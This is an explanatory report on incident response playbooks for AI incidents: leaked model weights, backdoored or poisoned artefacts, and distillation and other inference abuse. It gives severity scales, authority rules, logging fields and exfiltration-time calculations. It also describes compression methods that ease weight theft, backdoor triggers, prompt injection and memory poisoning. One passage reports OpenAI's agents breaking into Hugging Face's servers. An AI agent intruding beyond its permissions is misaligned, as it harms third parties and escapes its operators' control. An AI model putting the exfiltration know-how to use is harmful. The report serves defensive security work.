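# Incident response playbooks for AI incidents: weight leaks, compromised artefacts and inference abuse

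## What is an incident response playbook, and why do AI incidents need their own?

An incident response playbook is a written procedure for handling one kind of security incident. It sets out who does what, in what order and on whose authority. An organisation might keep one for ransomware, one for phishing and one for stolen passwords. Organisations that build or run AI systems also face incidents that these playbooks handle badly. An intruder might copy the files that make up a trained model, or an attacker might alter a model, dataset or software package before the victim loads it. Thousands of accounts that appear to belong to ordinary customers might also work together to get something from a model that its owner forbids.

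### The vocabulary

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. Most events are harmless. An incident is an event that harms, or imminently threatens, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. This includes someone reading or changing something they should not, or stopping the system from working.

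The definition that Nelson and colleagues quote from a 2014 US statute also covers violations of law, security policy or acceptable use policy. This addition is important for AI because a customer who misuses a model through its normal interface may read nothing secret, alter nothing and interrupt nothing. A team that looks only for harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability could then decide that no incident has happened.

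The incident response plan sets roles, authority and severity levels for all incidents across the organisation, and each playbook works under it. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write a detailed procedure for every situation. They advise organisations to cover the most common kinds of incident and the few processes that somebody may need in a hurry, such as rebuilding the system that all staff use to log in.

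A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's telemetry (its logs and measurements), investigates alerts and escalates the serious ones. Many organisations hire an outside firm to do this.

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Inference is running the model to produce outputs. Most customers do this through an application or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. An artefact is any file used to build or run an AI system: the weights, a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), a dataset, an adapter (a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour), a container or a code package.

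### The response cycle

NIST's August 2012 guide, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 2, described incident response as a cycle of four phases. Revision 3 replaced it on 3 April 2025 and uses the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework.

| Function | What the organisation does | Phase in Revision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets and monitors its strategy, expectations and policy on cyber risk | Preparation |
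| Identify | Works out its current risks, and collects improvements from all the other functions | Preparation; the improvement work also runs through the three later phases |
| Protect | Uses safeguards to manage those risks | Preparation |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks, and declares an incident when the facts meet its criteria | Detection and analysis |
| Respond | Sorts, investigates, contains and eradicates the incident, and notifies those who must know | Containment, eradication and recovery |
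| Recover | Restores systems and checks that they work normally | Containment, eradication and recovery |

Only the detect, respond and recover functions are incident response proper. The other three functions continue all year and support it. Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two and then hold a review. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery can take weeks or months, so in the new model responders share lessons immediately instead of holding them for the final review.

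Revision 3 also dropped most of the practical instruction, because Nelson and colleagues no longer thought one static publication could hold details that change so often and differ so much between technologies. A company that opens it on the day someone steals a model will find a list of outcomes to reach but few of the steps, which have to come from a playbook. For examples, Revision 3 refers readers to a set of playbooks that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in 2021, before most organisations had a large language model to protect.

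Three activities in the cycle matter most for what follows. Containment stops an incident from spreading before its cause is removed, for instance by disconnecting an infected laptop from the network. Eradication removes the cause by deleting the malware, disabling the breached accounts and fixing the weakness that let the attacker in. Recovery restores systems, often from backups, which responders should first check for signs of compromise. This approach assumes that the defender controls whatever is affected and can tell a clean copy from a compromised one and an intruder from a legitimate user.

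### Where AI incidents break the pattern

Suppose an intruder uses a contractor's stolen password to download a checkpoint from cloud storage. The company locks the account within minutes, which prevents further copying, but it cannot delete the copy on the intruder's hardware. The closest published evidence concerns open-weight models, whose developers release the weights on purpose. Nobody can recall such a model after release, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), and users can get round its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training it further) or jailbreaking (writing prompts that defeat its refusals). A thief is in much the same position as someone who downloaded an open model, except that the owner may not know who the thief is.

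A developer can act against misuse of a model that stays on its own servers. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts that were using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. When someone runs a copy on private hardware, the developer has no account to ban and probably no log to read.

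Tampering poses a different problem. Microsoft reported that on 31 March 2026 attackers compromised Axios, a popular JavaScript package for making web requests, and two newly published versions began downloading from a server the attackers controlled. Ordinary incident response handles this reasonably well. Engineers can look up which machines installed the bad versions, isolate those machines, and go back to an earlier release. AI systems depend on packages like this too.

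A tampered model is harder to deal with. An attacker who controls part of a model's training can teach it to behave normally unless its input contains a chosen phrase. Testers who never type that phrase will see only normal behaviour, and they cannot read the weights line by line as they might read source code. They can check that a file is identical to a trusted copy, but this helps only if the trusted copy was clean.

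Even when an AI incident involves no attacker, testing a fix proves less than responders are used to. Microsoft's *Incident response for AI* describes the usual routine as replaying the failure, finding the defect, patching it and showing that the same input no longer produces the bad result. But a model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow. Its bad behaviour can also come from training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's own context acting together, with no single defect to isolate. Microsoft therefore works in stages. Its responders try to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs or restricting access, widen those measures over the next 24 hours, and take longer over the underlying fix. After each stage they keep monitoring the system under varied conditions, because one successful test is weak evidence that the problem is solved.

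An inference abuse campaign is coordinated misuse of a model through its normal interface, using many accounts or stolen credentials. One common form is the distillation campaign, which collects a model's outputs to train another model without permission. MeriTalk reported that on 8 September 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI accused six China-based companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from US models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that an earlier White House memo alleged that such campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. These are one government's accusations, but the method they describe requires no malware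 or break-in. An abuser with a valid account sends requests that look much like anyone else's, and the model answers them as designed. The pattern may be visible only when someone compares accounts, and closing one account among tens of thousands has almost no effect.

Much of ordinary incident response still applies to AI incidents. Microsoft's list of practices to keep begins with clear ownership, where an incident commander directs the response and need not be the strongest technical expert. Responders should start containing the harm before they understand it, and investigate in parallel. Staff should feel free to raise an alarm early, because a late escalation can do far more harm than an unnecessary one.

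Conventional security telemetry may miss an AI incident. It covers network traffic, logins, file changes and running processes, but an AI incident may appear instead as odd outputs, a burst of user complaints, or a shift in the scores of a classifier, a program that sorts content into allowed and forbidden. Microsoft observes that many organisations do not yet collect these signals and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. Privacy settings can also limit the evidence. Keeping few logs, for short periods and without names, protects users but leaves investigators little from which to reconstruct what an attacker did. Organisations need to decide how to balance privacy against logging before an incident, because they cannot recover logs they never kept.

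### Developers and deployers

The right action depends heavily on who is using the playbook. A model developer controls the weights, the training pipeline and the servers that answer requests, so it can revoke API access, isolate an inference endpoint (the address to which customers send requests), freeze fine-tuning, return to a trusted earlier checkpoint, or retrain the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists these actions for developers and gives a much shorter list for organisations that only deploy models. A deployer can cut off a compromised integration, disable the affected application, and coordinate with the provider.

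A bank whose customer-service assistant runs on another company's model cannot inspect that model or roll it back, and if it needs the provider's logs, it has to ask for them. It can still investigate its own systems. Microsoft published a playbook for this kind of investigation in June 2026, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. The playbook covers activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services, including jailbreak attempts, exposed credentials and suspected access to data.

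Some organisations fall between the two positions, such as a firm that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it. The firm did not train the original model and may know little about its history, but it now has its own artefacts that an attacker could copy or alter. It needs parts of the developer's playbook and cannot count on a provider to carry out the rest.

Dependence on a provider can also hamper the investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators tried to reverse-engineer the attack with advanced closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, CBS News reported, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Responders who plan to use AI for forensics would benefit from checking beforehand which models allow this work.

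### How much playbooks matter, according to one expert survey

Gekker and colleagues set out to rank what the AI security field should do next. Their team included researchers from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, from the research organisation RAND, and from several other bodies. They report drawing on more than 20 experts. Five of these gave interviews at the start, which helped the team to draw up a list of possible projects. Fourteen people then met in a workshop, added ideas and scored each project for importance. Seven more estimated how much effort each would take, and the researchers counted the efforts already under way. They combined the figures like this:

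$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

"Develop incident response frameworks and playbooks" ranked third in the published list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, with a score of 1.00. It ranked fourth on the raw scores because protocols for auditing AI companies scored 1.74, but the final lists show those protocols only under importance.

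Playbooks were not among the ten priorities rated most important. Their importance score was 11.50, against 46.89 for the top item, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets. The experts rated playbooks as a good return on modest effort, which is weaker praise than third place suggests. The scores are also sensitive to individual ratings. Gekker and colleagues converted the five-point importance scale to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so with 14 people scoring, one participant who moves from a four to a five raises the average by more than six points. They acknowledge this sensitivity in small groups and say that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

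Their account of what is missing comes from specialist authors, who wrote the individual chapters from their own knowledge and research and did not confine themselves to the workshop's discussions. The chapter on playbooks describes the current response to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. Established practice already covers data leaks and privacy breaches, but largely not model theft, attacks on a model's integrity, manipulated inputs or models acting against their operators' intentions. Responders lack clear ways to detect these incidents, trace who was responsible or repair the damage. The authors want separate playbooks for developers, deployers and regulators, with explicit authority to take disruptive steps such as shutting down an endpoint, and exercises to test the playbooks before the field adopts them widely. They also warn against starting from nothing, since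 many efforts already exist. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has a response framework, and CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) has a playbook for sharing information.

Several authors stand to gain if the field takes their advice. Irregular sells red-teaming (simulated attacks), security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. Two authors co-founded it and hold equity, and its researchers helped to design the study. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. The declaration of interests lists red-teaming, auditing, standards, public investment and the control of agents as recommendations that could bring these companies business. It does not list playbooks, though a call for more exercises and response tools is close to Irregular's business. RAND gave its independent peer reviewers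 the full declaration and asked them to check whether the method could favour the authors' interests.

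## What should a playbook contain, and who may decide what?

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a template for AI playbooks and six samples. A playbook based on the template first describes the incident and the alerts or reports that reveal it. It then gives the severity criteria, the people to notify, a checklist of immediate containment steps, and the technical procedure for removing the cause and restoring the system. It ends with pre-approved messages to staff and outsiders.

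A responder also needs to know which evidence to save, how to test the repaired system and when to close the incident. The template has no separate place for these. The framework covers evidence and testing in its general workflow, but a responder should not have to look for them there during an incident.

### Trigger and confirmation

The trigger is the event that prompts a responder to open the playbook. It may be an automatic alert, but the Coalition for Secure AI also wants organisations to take in reports from staff, complaints from users and warnings from suppliers. If the trigger is "suspicious access to model files", the responder has to work out what counts as suspicious. A specific trigger is more useful, such as an account starting to download the weights when it has never read them before, or a file's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) no longer matching the recorded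 one.

The responder then has to confirm that the alarm is real and find out what kind of incident it is. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, may help here. A panel of OWASP experts wrote it for security staff with no deep knowledge of generative AI. Its chapter on telling AI incidents from ordinary cyber incidents gives diagnostic criteria for each layer of an AI system and a quick reference table. The coalition's framework is stronger on the later steps, from containment onwards.

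OWASP's panel wrote in July 2025 that there was no widely accepted definition of an AI incident, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) was still quoting that passage in February 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories at a NIST workshop that May. An "AI cybersecurity incident" is an attack on the AI system itself, such as model theft or a compromise of the models and datasets in its supply chain. An "AI-induced incident" is harm caused by the use or failure of AI. Examples include a state running cyber operations through multiple accounts with an AI provider, and someone using distillation to train an uncensored version of a model. NIST plans separate guidance for the two categories.

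The split makes sense for writing guidance, but it could cause trouble inside a company where the security team handles attacks and a trust and safety team handles misuse. An intruder might steal a customer's API key, which looks like an attack, and then use it to collect outputs for distillation, which looks like misuse. Each team could reasonably leave the case to the other. The playbook should therefore name one team to handle the first alarm, whatever the category. It should also limit the time for confirmation. If the responder cannot rule out an incident within, say, 15 minutes, they should treat the alarm as real and start the next step.

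### Severity

The severity level determines whom the responder wakes up and how much disruption the organisation will accept. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends judging it by how far the damage could spread, what regulators might require and how the incident affects customers. Microsoft warns against relying on a formula, because the same technical fault is more serious in a model that gives wrong medical information than in one that gets trivia questions wrong. Microsoft also warns that if a classification has no category for harms such as dangerous instructions, staff will file them under "other" and the organisation will lose track of them.

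One scale can still cover all three kinds of incident if each level has concrete examples. The examples below are illustrative, and an organisation would replace them with its own.

| Level | Weight leak | Compromised artefact | Inference abuse campaign | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A complete copy of an unreleased model's weights has left the company's control | A tampered model or package is running in production and affecting customers | Accounts are getting help with severe harm, such as weapons development, or large-scale extraction continues despite blocks | On-call engineer, incident commander and an executive, at any hour |
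| S2 | An intruder opened the store that holds the weights, and the logs cannot rule out copying | A tampered file entered training or production, with no sign of harm yet | Many linked accounts are collecting outputs, but blocks are slowing them | On-call engineer and incident commander, at any hour |
| S3 | A password for the weights store leaked, but the logs show that nobody used it | A tampered package reached one developer's machine, which has no access to production | A few linked accounts are breaking the usage policy without serious harm | On-call engineer; the commander reviews it the next working day |
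| S4 | Someone tried to reach the weights and failed | A scanner caught the file before anyone loaded it | One account broke the policy and has no visible link to others | On-call engineer records it |

Microsoft's point about context applies to every column. If someone steals a company's unmodified copy of an open-weight model, the thief gains nothing that was not already public. But if the company had fine-tuned that model on patient records, the theft could be an S1 incident, because the weights may reveal some of those records. When responders are unsure between two levels, they should start at the higher one and step down later, since waking an executive unnecessarily does little harm.

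*AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four labels in its plan for a shared research platform in Finland, where staff are on call around the clock for S1 incidents. Its initial targets for the prototype are to detect S1 incidents within four hours on average and to contain them within 24. *How Ready is Your Ready?* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2022) sets a shorter limit of 140 minutes for a successful response in its exercises, because the security company CrowdStrike had found that many state and criminal attackers need about that long to extend their access. An organisation that takes four hours to notice such an attacker may find that the attacker has already reached several systems.

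### Immediate actions and the authority to take them

An on-call engineer who knows how to stop an incident may still hesitate if stopping it means cutting off a paying customer. The Coalition for Secure AI gives an example responsibility matrix that should prevent this. R marks whoever does the work, A the person with the final say, C those who give advice and I those who are only informed.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI/ML engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
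|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | A | R | I | I |
| Technical investigation | C | A/R | I | I |
| Take the model offline | A | R | C | I |
| External communications | C | I | A | R |
| Post-mortem report | A | R | C | C |

The matrix makes one person accountable for the most disruptive step, taking a model offline. It does not cover smaller and more frequent actions, such as revoking a key, and it has no column for executives. It requires the legal team's advice before a shutdown but has no rule for when no lawyer is available. The coalition tells organisations to adapt the matrix, and these gaps are the first places to do so.

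A workable rule is to match authority to how many people an action affects and how easily the organisation can undo it. The on-call engineer may then act alone when an action affects few people and is easy to undo. They may revoke an API key, throttle or suspend an account, quarantine a file, or block further downloads from the weights store. They inform the incident commander afterwards.

The incident commander decides on actions that affect many customers for a short time, such as taking an endpoint offline, returning everyone to an earlier version of the model, turning off a feature, freezing fine-tuning or suspending a large group of accounts. An executive decides whether to withdraw a model from the market or delete it, because either step may break contracts and is hard to reverse. The playbook names a deputy for each role. It should also let the commander take a model offline temporarily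 if no executive responds within a set time, so that a dangerous model does not keep running while the commander waits for a reply.

Even a narrow action can have wide effects. Several of the playbooks in the Stevens study automatically disabled accounts during a password-guessing attack, which could have locked out the administrators who were supposed to stop the attack. One of the experts who graded those playbooks insisted that a human decide on any action that affects critical accounts or services. The engineer's authority to revoke keys should therefore exclude a short list of critical keys, such as one that a hospital's service depends on, and the commander should decide whether to revoke those. If the SOC is outsourced, its contract has to specify separately what it may do.

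The idea of graded responses predates the coalition's framework. In 2023, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed "deployment corrections" for models that prove dangerous after release. As Tech Policy Press (2024) describes the proposal, a developer prepares triggers and a playbook, monitors the model, carries out the response, then recovers and follows up. The mildest responses block particular users or limit how often people can query the model. Stronger ones disable certain capabilities or forbid certain uses, and the last resort is to shut the model down.

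Tech Policy Press gives the example of a hostile group that uses a model for cyberattacks. The developer blocks the group's accounts if it can identify them. Otherwise, it may have to restrict the model to customers it has already vetted. Restricting access is far more disruptive because it shuts out every unvetted customer along with the attackers, so the commander or an executive should make that decision.

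Deployment corrections all rely on the developer still controlling access to the model, so they are a good basis for a playbook on inference abuse but a poor one for a playbook on leaks.

Someone also has to keep these decisions consistent with each other. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected* describes how Google's trust and safety staff do this for generative AI incidents. A single owner assembles the response teams, sets priorities by risk, keeps one live document as the agreed record and informs executives. The owner also looks for effects on other products, which separate teams could miss. In a long incident, the commander has to plan relief for responders as well. Microsoft notes that people who review abuse of AI systems may spend days looking at violent or exploitative material, and recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers.

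### Saving evidence without delaying containment

Microsoft's advice to stop the harm before investigating it conflicts with that of the Coalition for Secure AI, which recommends making forensic copies before containment. There are good reasons for both, because an attacker who is still copying files does more damage every minute, and some containment measures destroy evidence. For example, the coalition suggests resetting the memory and purging the conversation history of AI assistants that remember earlier conversations. This removes any instructions the attacker planted there, but also the best record of what the attacker was trying to do.

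A playbook can resolve much of the conflict between containing an incident and preserving evidence by separating the containment steps that destroy evidence from those that don't. Revoking a key or throttling an account leaves the logs intact, so the engineer can do it immediately. Resetting a memory, deleting a poisoned document or rebuilding a server erases evidence, so the playbook should tell the engineer to copy that evidence immediately beforehand. If copying would take too long, the engineer can often disconnect the machine from the network and leave it running, which cuts off the attacker and preserves the contents of the machine's memory until someone can copy them.

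The coalition's list of evidence includes copies of the model weights and of the vector database, a store of documents in numerical form that the model can search. A copy of the weights is worth as much to a thief as the original, so the evidence store needs protection as strict as the original's. Without it, the investigation may create an opportunity for a second leak.

Some evidence exists only if the organisation recorded it before the incident. Because a model's answers vary, investigators cannot rerun it to discover what it told someone last Tuesday. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants organisations to save the original outputs, and it recommends twelve fields for each log entry:

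| What investigators need to know | Fields to record |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and when | Timestamp; identity of the user or machine; a trace or session number that links entries across systems |
| What went in and what came out | Prompt; output; documents the model retrieved; tools it called |
| Which model answered | Model name and version |
| Whether the pattern looks abnormal | Number of tokens; response time; the model's confidence score; drift, meaning a gradual change in inputs or outputs |

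These fields suit inference abuse best. An unusual number of tokens may indicate that someone is scraping outputs, and the identity field lets analysts compare accounts. The list has no separate field for the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or for settings such as randomness, although the coalition stresses elsewhere that investigators need both.

The fields also have limited use in the other two kinds of incident. A thief who copies a checkpoint from cloud storage never sends the model a prompt, so the evidence is in the storage logs, which show who read which file, how much data left and where it went. For a compromised artefact, investigators need checksums and a record of origins. Waseem and colleagues plan to record which datasets went into each training run and which model came out, which would let a team that finds a poisoned dataset look up every model it may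 have affected. They also plan to keep logs that nobody can alter afterwards, which matters if the intruder has administrator rights.

Full logs are also expensive to store, so the coalition advises setting retention periods during system design. It also warns that attackers can target the AI tools that investigators use to read logs. A log of an attack on a language model may well contain instructions written to manipulate language models, so these tools should run in isolation, without permission to change anything.

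### Removing the cause and testing the repair

After containment, engineers remove the cause, and the Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes repairs by where that cause lies. Engineers delete poisoned data and rebuild whatever the system computed from it. They replace a damaged model with an earlier safe version. A weakness in deployment may need only a new system prompt or stricter access controls. Lists of blocked inputs are not a repair. Microsoft uses them to gain time, but expects attackers to find wordings they do not cover.

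The coalition then wants testers to try to repeat the attack before the system returns to service. Random variation makes this test easy to misread. Suppose the repaired model still gives the harmful answer with probability *p* each time it receives a certain prompt. If the runs are independent, the chance that a tester sees no failure in *n* attempts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fix still fails 2% of the time, fifty test runs will all pass about 36% of the time. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% needs 299 passes in a row. Those runs cover only one prompt, and a real attacker will try others. A playbook should therefore state how many runs and how many variations of the attack the testers must try, and what failure rate the organisation will accept, rather than just telling them to "verify the fix". The organisation can then restore the service in stages, with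 closer monitoring and a named person who approves each stage.

### Messages and closing criteria

The playbook can hold short message templates so that responders don't have to write the first message during the incident. Each template has blanks for the time, the affected service and the next update, and the playbook lists the names and phone numbers of the people who must receive the messages. In the coalition's matrix, the legal team has the final say over external messages and the communications team sends them. The incident commander advises, and should make sure no message reveals a containment step before engineers have taken it.

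The last part of a playbook should define when the incident is over. Reasonable criteria are that engineers have removed the attacker's way in, the tests have passed, the monitoring period has ended without a recurrence, the required notices have gone out, and every remaining task has an owner and a date. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a review within one to two weeks of the resolution. These criteria suit a weight leak poorly, because the stolen copy may still exist when every task is complete. The organisation can close the emergency response, but someone has to keep watching for signs that the copy is in use.

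### Playbooks that software can run

Most playbooks are text documents or flow charts. Shaked (2022) criticised such free-form playbooks as error-prone, often verbose and hard to follow during a real incident. One alternative is CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a format from the standards body OASIS in which a playbook is a structured file that both people and software can read.

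According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a CACAO playbook consists of linked steps. An action step contains a command for a computer or an instruction for a person. Other steps branch on a condition, repeat until something changes, run several actions in parallel or call another playbook. The file also specifies who or what carries out each command and which system it affects. Its author can sign it digitally and later revoke it. The signature matters because a forged playbook could make a company's own software shut down its systems.

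The first of the coalition's six sample playbooks is for detecting poisoned training data. A program scans the dataset for odd labels or shifts in its make-up, then a person compares the results with known poisoning patterns and judges whether poisoning is likely. The playbook ends there, with no instructions for handling a poisoned dataset.

The other five go further. One deals with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Three cover poisoning of an AI agent's memory or of the documents and labels a system searches. The last covers server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into making requests on their behalf, in this case for cloud credentials. In 2019, an attacker used this method to take personal data on more than 106 million people from the bank Capital One. The bank had logs of the activity, but no automatic alarm went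 off.

None of the six samples covers stolen weights or distillation, although the framework's summary names "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as an example of a playbook to write. The request forgery sample is the closest. Its steps are to isolate the compromised machine and disable its keys, alert the SOC, reduce excessive permissions, use the storage logs to measure how much data left, and notify regulators and customers. An AI company could adapt this for a theft of weights from cloud storage, but it would have to work out for itself what to do about the thief's copy.

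The samples also omit steps that the coalition recommends elsewhere. None of the five that include containment has a step for copying the evidence first or for testing the repair before closing the incident. All five use a playbook type ("incident-response") and a step type ("decision") that are missing from the coalition's lists of CACAO types, so software that accepts only the listed types would reject them. They are useful as outlines, but an organisation should not load them into an automated system unchanged.

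### Can responders use playbooks?

Research on this question is sparse. Stevens and colleagues found almost no earlier measurements of whether playbooks help. *Do You Play It by the Books?* (Schlette, Empl and colleagues, 2024) has since studied playbooks and the factors that influence them. Stevens and colleagues worked with two US organisations that had never used playbooks. They taught twelve employees two standard methods for writing them, one based on NIST's older incident handling guide and one that produces a flow chart. Each employee then wrote two playbooks for their own organisation, one for password guessing and one for the misuse of valid passwords.

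The employees found the methods fairly easy and took about 30 to 45 minutes on average to finish each playbook. Three outside experts judged 11 of the 24 playbooks too thin for real use. Seven lacked steps that the writer had taken for granted, such as checking whether a suspicious login was an administrator's routine work. Seven had wording vague enough to cause delays. Most left out at least some essential communication details, including whom to contact. The writers' years of experience made no clear difference to quality.

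One of the organisations then began using two of the best playbooks, and the researchers staged attacks without warning its staff. In the first exercise, two experienced defenders noticed the password guessing within 12 minutes and traced it within an hour. They mostly credited their own experience, and one said that at some point "looking at the playbook just slowed me down". A junior technician saw the alert at least 19 times over 14 days before recognising it. The technician had not known what an alert would look like on the new dashboard, and so never opened the playbook. In the second exercise, the same technician missed the attack, and the researchers stopped after 11 days.

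These failures suggest some easy improvements. A playbook's first page can show a picture of the alert beside a title that distinguishes the playbook from the others in the binder. The playbook can give the exact commands, which even the experienced defenders had to search for online. It can also list what a first report must contain, since the junior technician's supervisor rejected three reports for lack of detail.

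After the first two exercises, the organisation redesigned its playbooks and the procedures around them, and novices did better in the third. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only five people took part. One of the two novices in the third exercise had also faced the same kind of attack in the second, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers chose password attacks partly because defenders know them well. A junior engineer who has never seen a weight theft or a distillation campaign will probably need more guidance than these technicians did.

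## What should an organisation do when model weights leak?

The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbooks don't cover stolen weights, so an organisation has to write its own playbook for them. That playbook needs four alternative first steps, because the best one depends on where the copied weights are and who copied them.

### Four cases with different first steps

| Case | Likely first sign | First step |
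|---|---|---|
| A transfer is in progress | Far more data than usual is leaving a server that holds weights | Cut the connection, then find out what it was |
| A theft ended some time ago | Investigators of another breach find that the intruder also read the weights | Copy the logs before they expire, and check whether the intruder is still inside |
| Someone has published the weights | A download link appears on a forum or hosting site | Save the page, identify the file and contact the host |
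| A licensee or insider leaked them | The copy matches one that a customer, contractor or employee held with permission | Suspend that party's access, and call the legal team before contacting them |

The on-call engineer should stop a running transfer before investigating it. If the alarm is false, a colleague can restart the download. The 15-minute limit for confirming other alarms is too long here, because a fast connection can transfer a tenth of a large model in that time.

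Responders should move more slowly if the theft ended months ago. The copy has already left the network, but the intruder may still be there and may respond to visible countermeasures by deleting logs or opening another way in. Responders should collect evidence quietly, identify the accounts and machines the intruder controls, and then remove all of that access at once. If they see more files leaving, they should act immediately. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before being discovered. A company that deletes its storage logs after 90 days may therefore have no record of the theft.

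In an insider case, the suspect may know the responders or be one of them, so the incident commander should keep the group small and check its members against the list of people who could access the weights. Investigators should talk to managers and colleagues as well as examine logs. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

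If the weights leak from a licensee, the owner depends on the contract for help with the investigation. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns companies that their contracts with AI vendors may not cover help with forensic investigations. A developer that gives its weights to customers could likewise find that its licences don't oblige them to help. Those licences should require customers to report a suspected leak, preserve the relevant logs and share them.

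News reports also use the word "leak" for incidents in which the weights may never have left the owner's servers. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private Discord chat had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was, according to AllSides' *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026). That report describes unauthorised use, which a model's owner can cut off. A month earlier, a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The first message to executives should therefore specify whether outsiders obtained the weights, the code or only access to the model.

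Public reports are a poor guide to how often thieves succeed. Many national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How long does a theft take?

Model weights are unusually large files, which gives the defender some time. If *S* is the size of a file in bytes and *B* is the speed of the connection in bits per second, the transfer takes

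$$T = \frac{8S}{B}$$

seconds, because a byte has eight bits. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB. At 1 Gbit/s, an ordinary speed for an office or server connection, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 133 minutes. At 10 Mbit/s it takes about 9.3 days.

The Finnish research platform aims to detect the most serious incidents within four hours. At the first speed, that would be too slow because the thief would already have the whole model, but at the second speed the thief would have less than 2% of it.

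These times are upper bounds, because a thief can shrink the file first. RAND advises defenders to assume four bits per parameter, since models still perform decently at that precision. Brown, Rivera and colleagues went further in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). Ordinary compression must produce a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. The researchers split the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest entry from a short list, and repeated this on the remaining error. They then rebuilt the model and trained it further to recover lost performance.

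The researchers compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A seven-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at about three bits and to 48.5% at about one and a half, though it received far less repair training. They suspect that larger models compress better, but they based this on how closely the rebuilt numbers matched the originals and did not run full tests of those models. For a one-trillion-parameter model, the last row of this table is a possibility to prepare for, but nobody has shown that it would work.

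| Version of the model | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 1 TB | 133 minutes | 9.3 days | 285 years |
| Four bits per parameter | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 4.6 days | 143 years |
| 1.15 bits per parameter | 144 GB | 19 minutes | 1.3 days | 41 years |

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

The last column shows why security specialists want to restrict how fast data can leave the places where weights are kept. An organisation can work out its own limit from the speed of its response. If it takes *t* seconds from the start of a transfer to stop it, and the organisation will accept losing at most a fraction *f* of the model, the fastest safe speed is

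$$B_{\max} = \frac{8fS}{t}$$

A team that needs 24 hours to respond to a leak, and accepts losing 1% of a 1 TB model in that time, has to limit outbound traffic to about 0.9 Mbit/s. If it can respond in one hour, it can allow about 22 Mbit/s. A faster response lets researchers and customers work with a looser limit.

RAND suggests a far stricter cap for researchers who run their own code on the weights, with total output below 1% of the model's size per year. For a 1 TB model this averages about 2,500 bits per second. RAND's example of a server that releases 400 KB an hour works out at about 890 bits per second. (The study gives "about 100 bits per second", apparently a confusion of bits with bytes.)

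RAND also raises the idea of a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 researchers used their full quota, they would take out 600 GB a year, which is more than a complete four-bit copy of the weights. An organisation that uses quotas also needs a cap on the total across all accounts.

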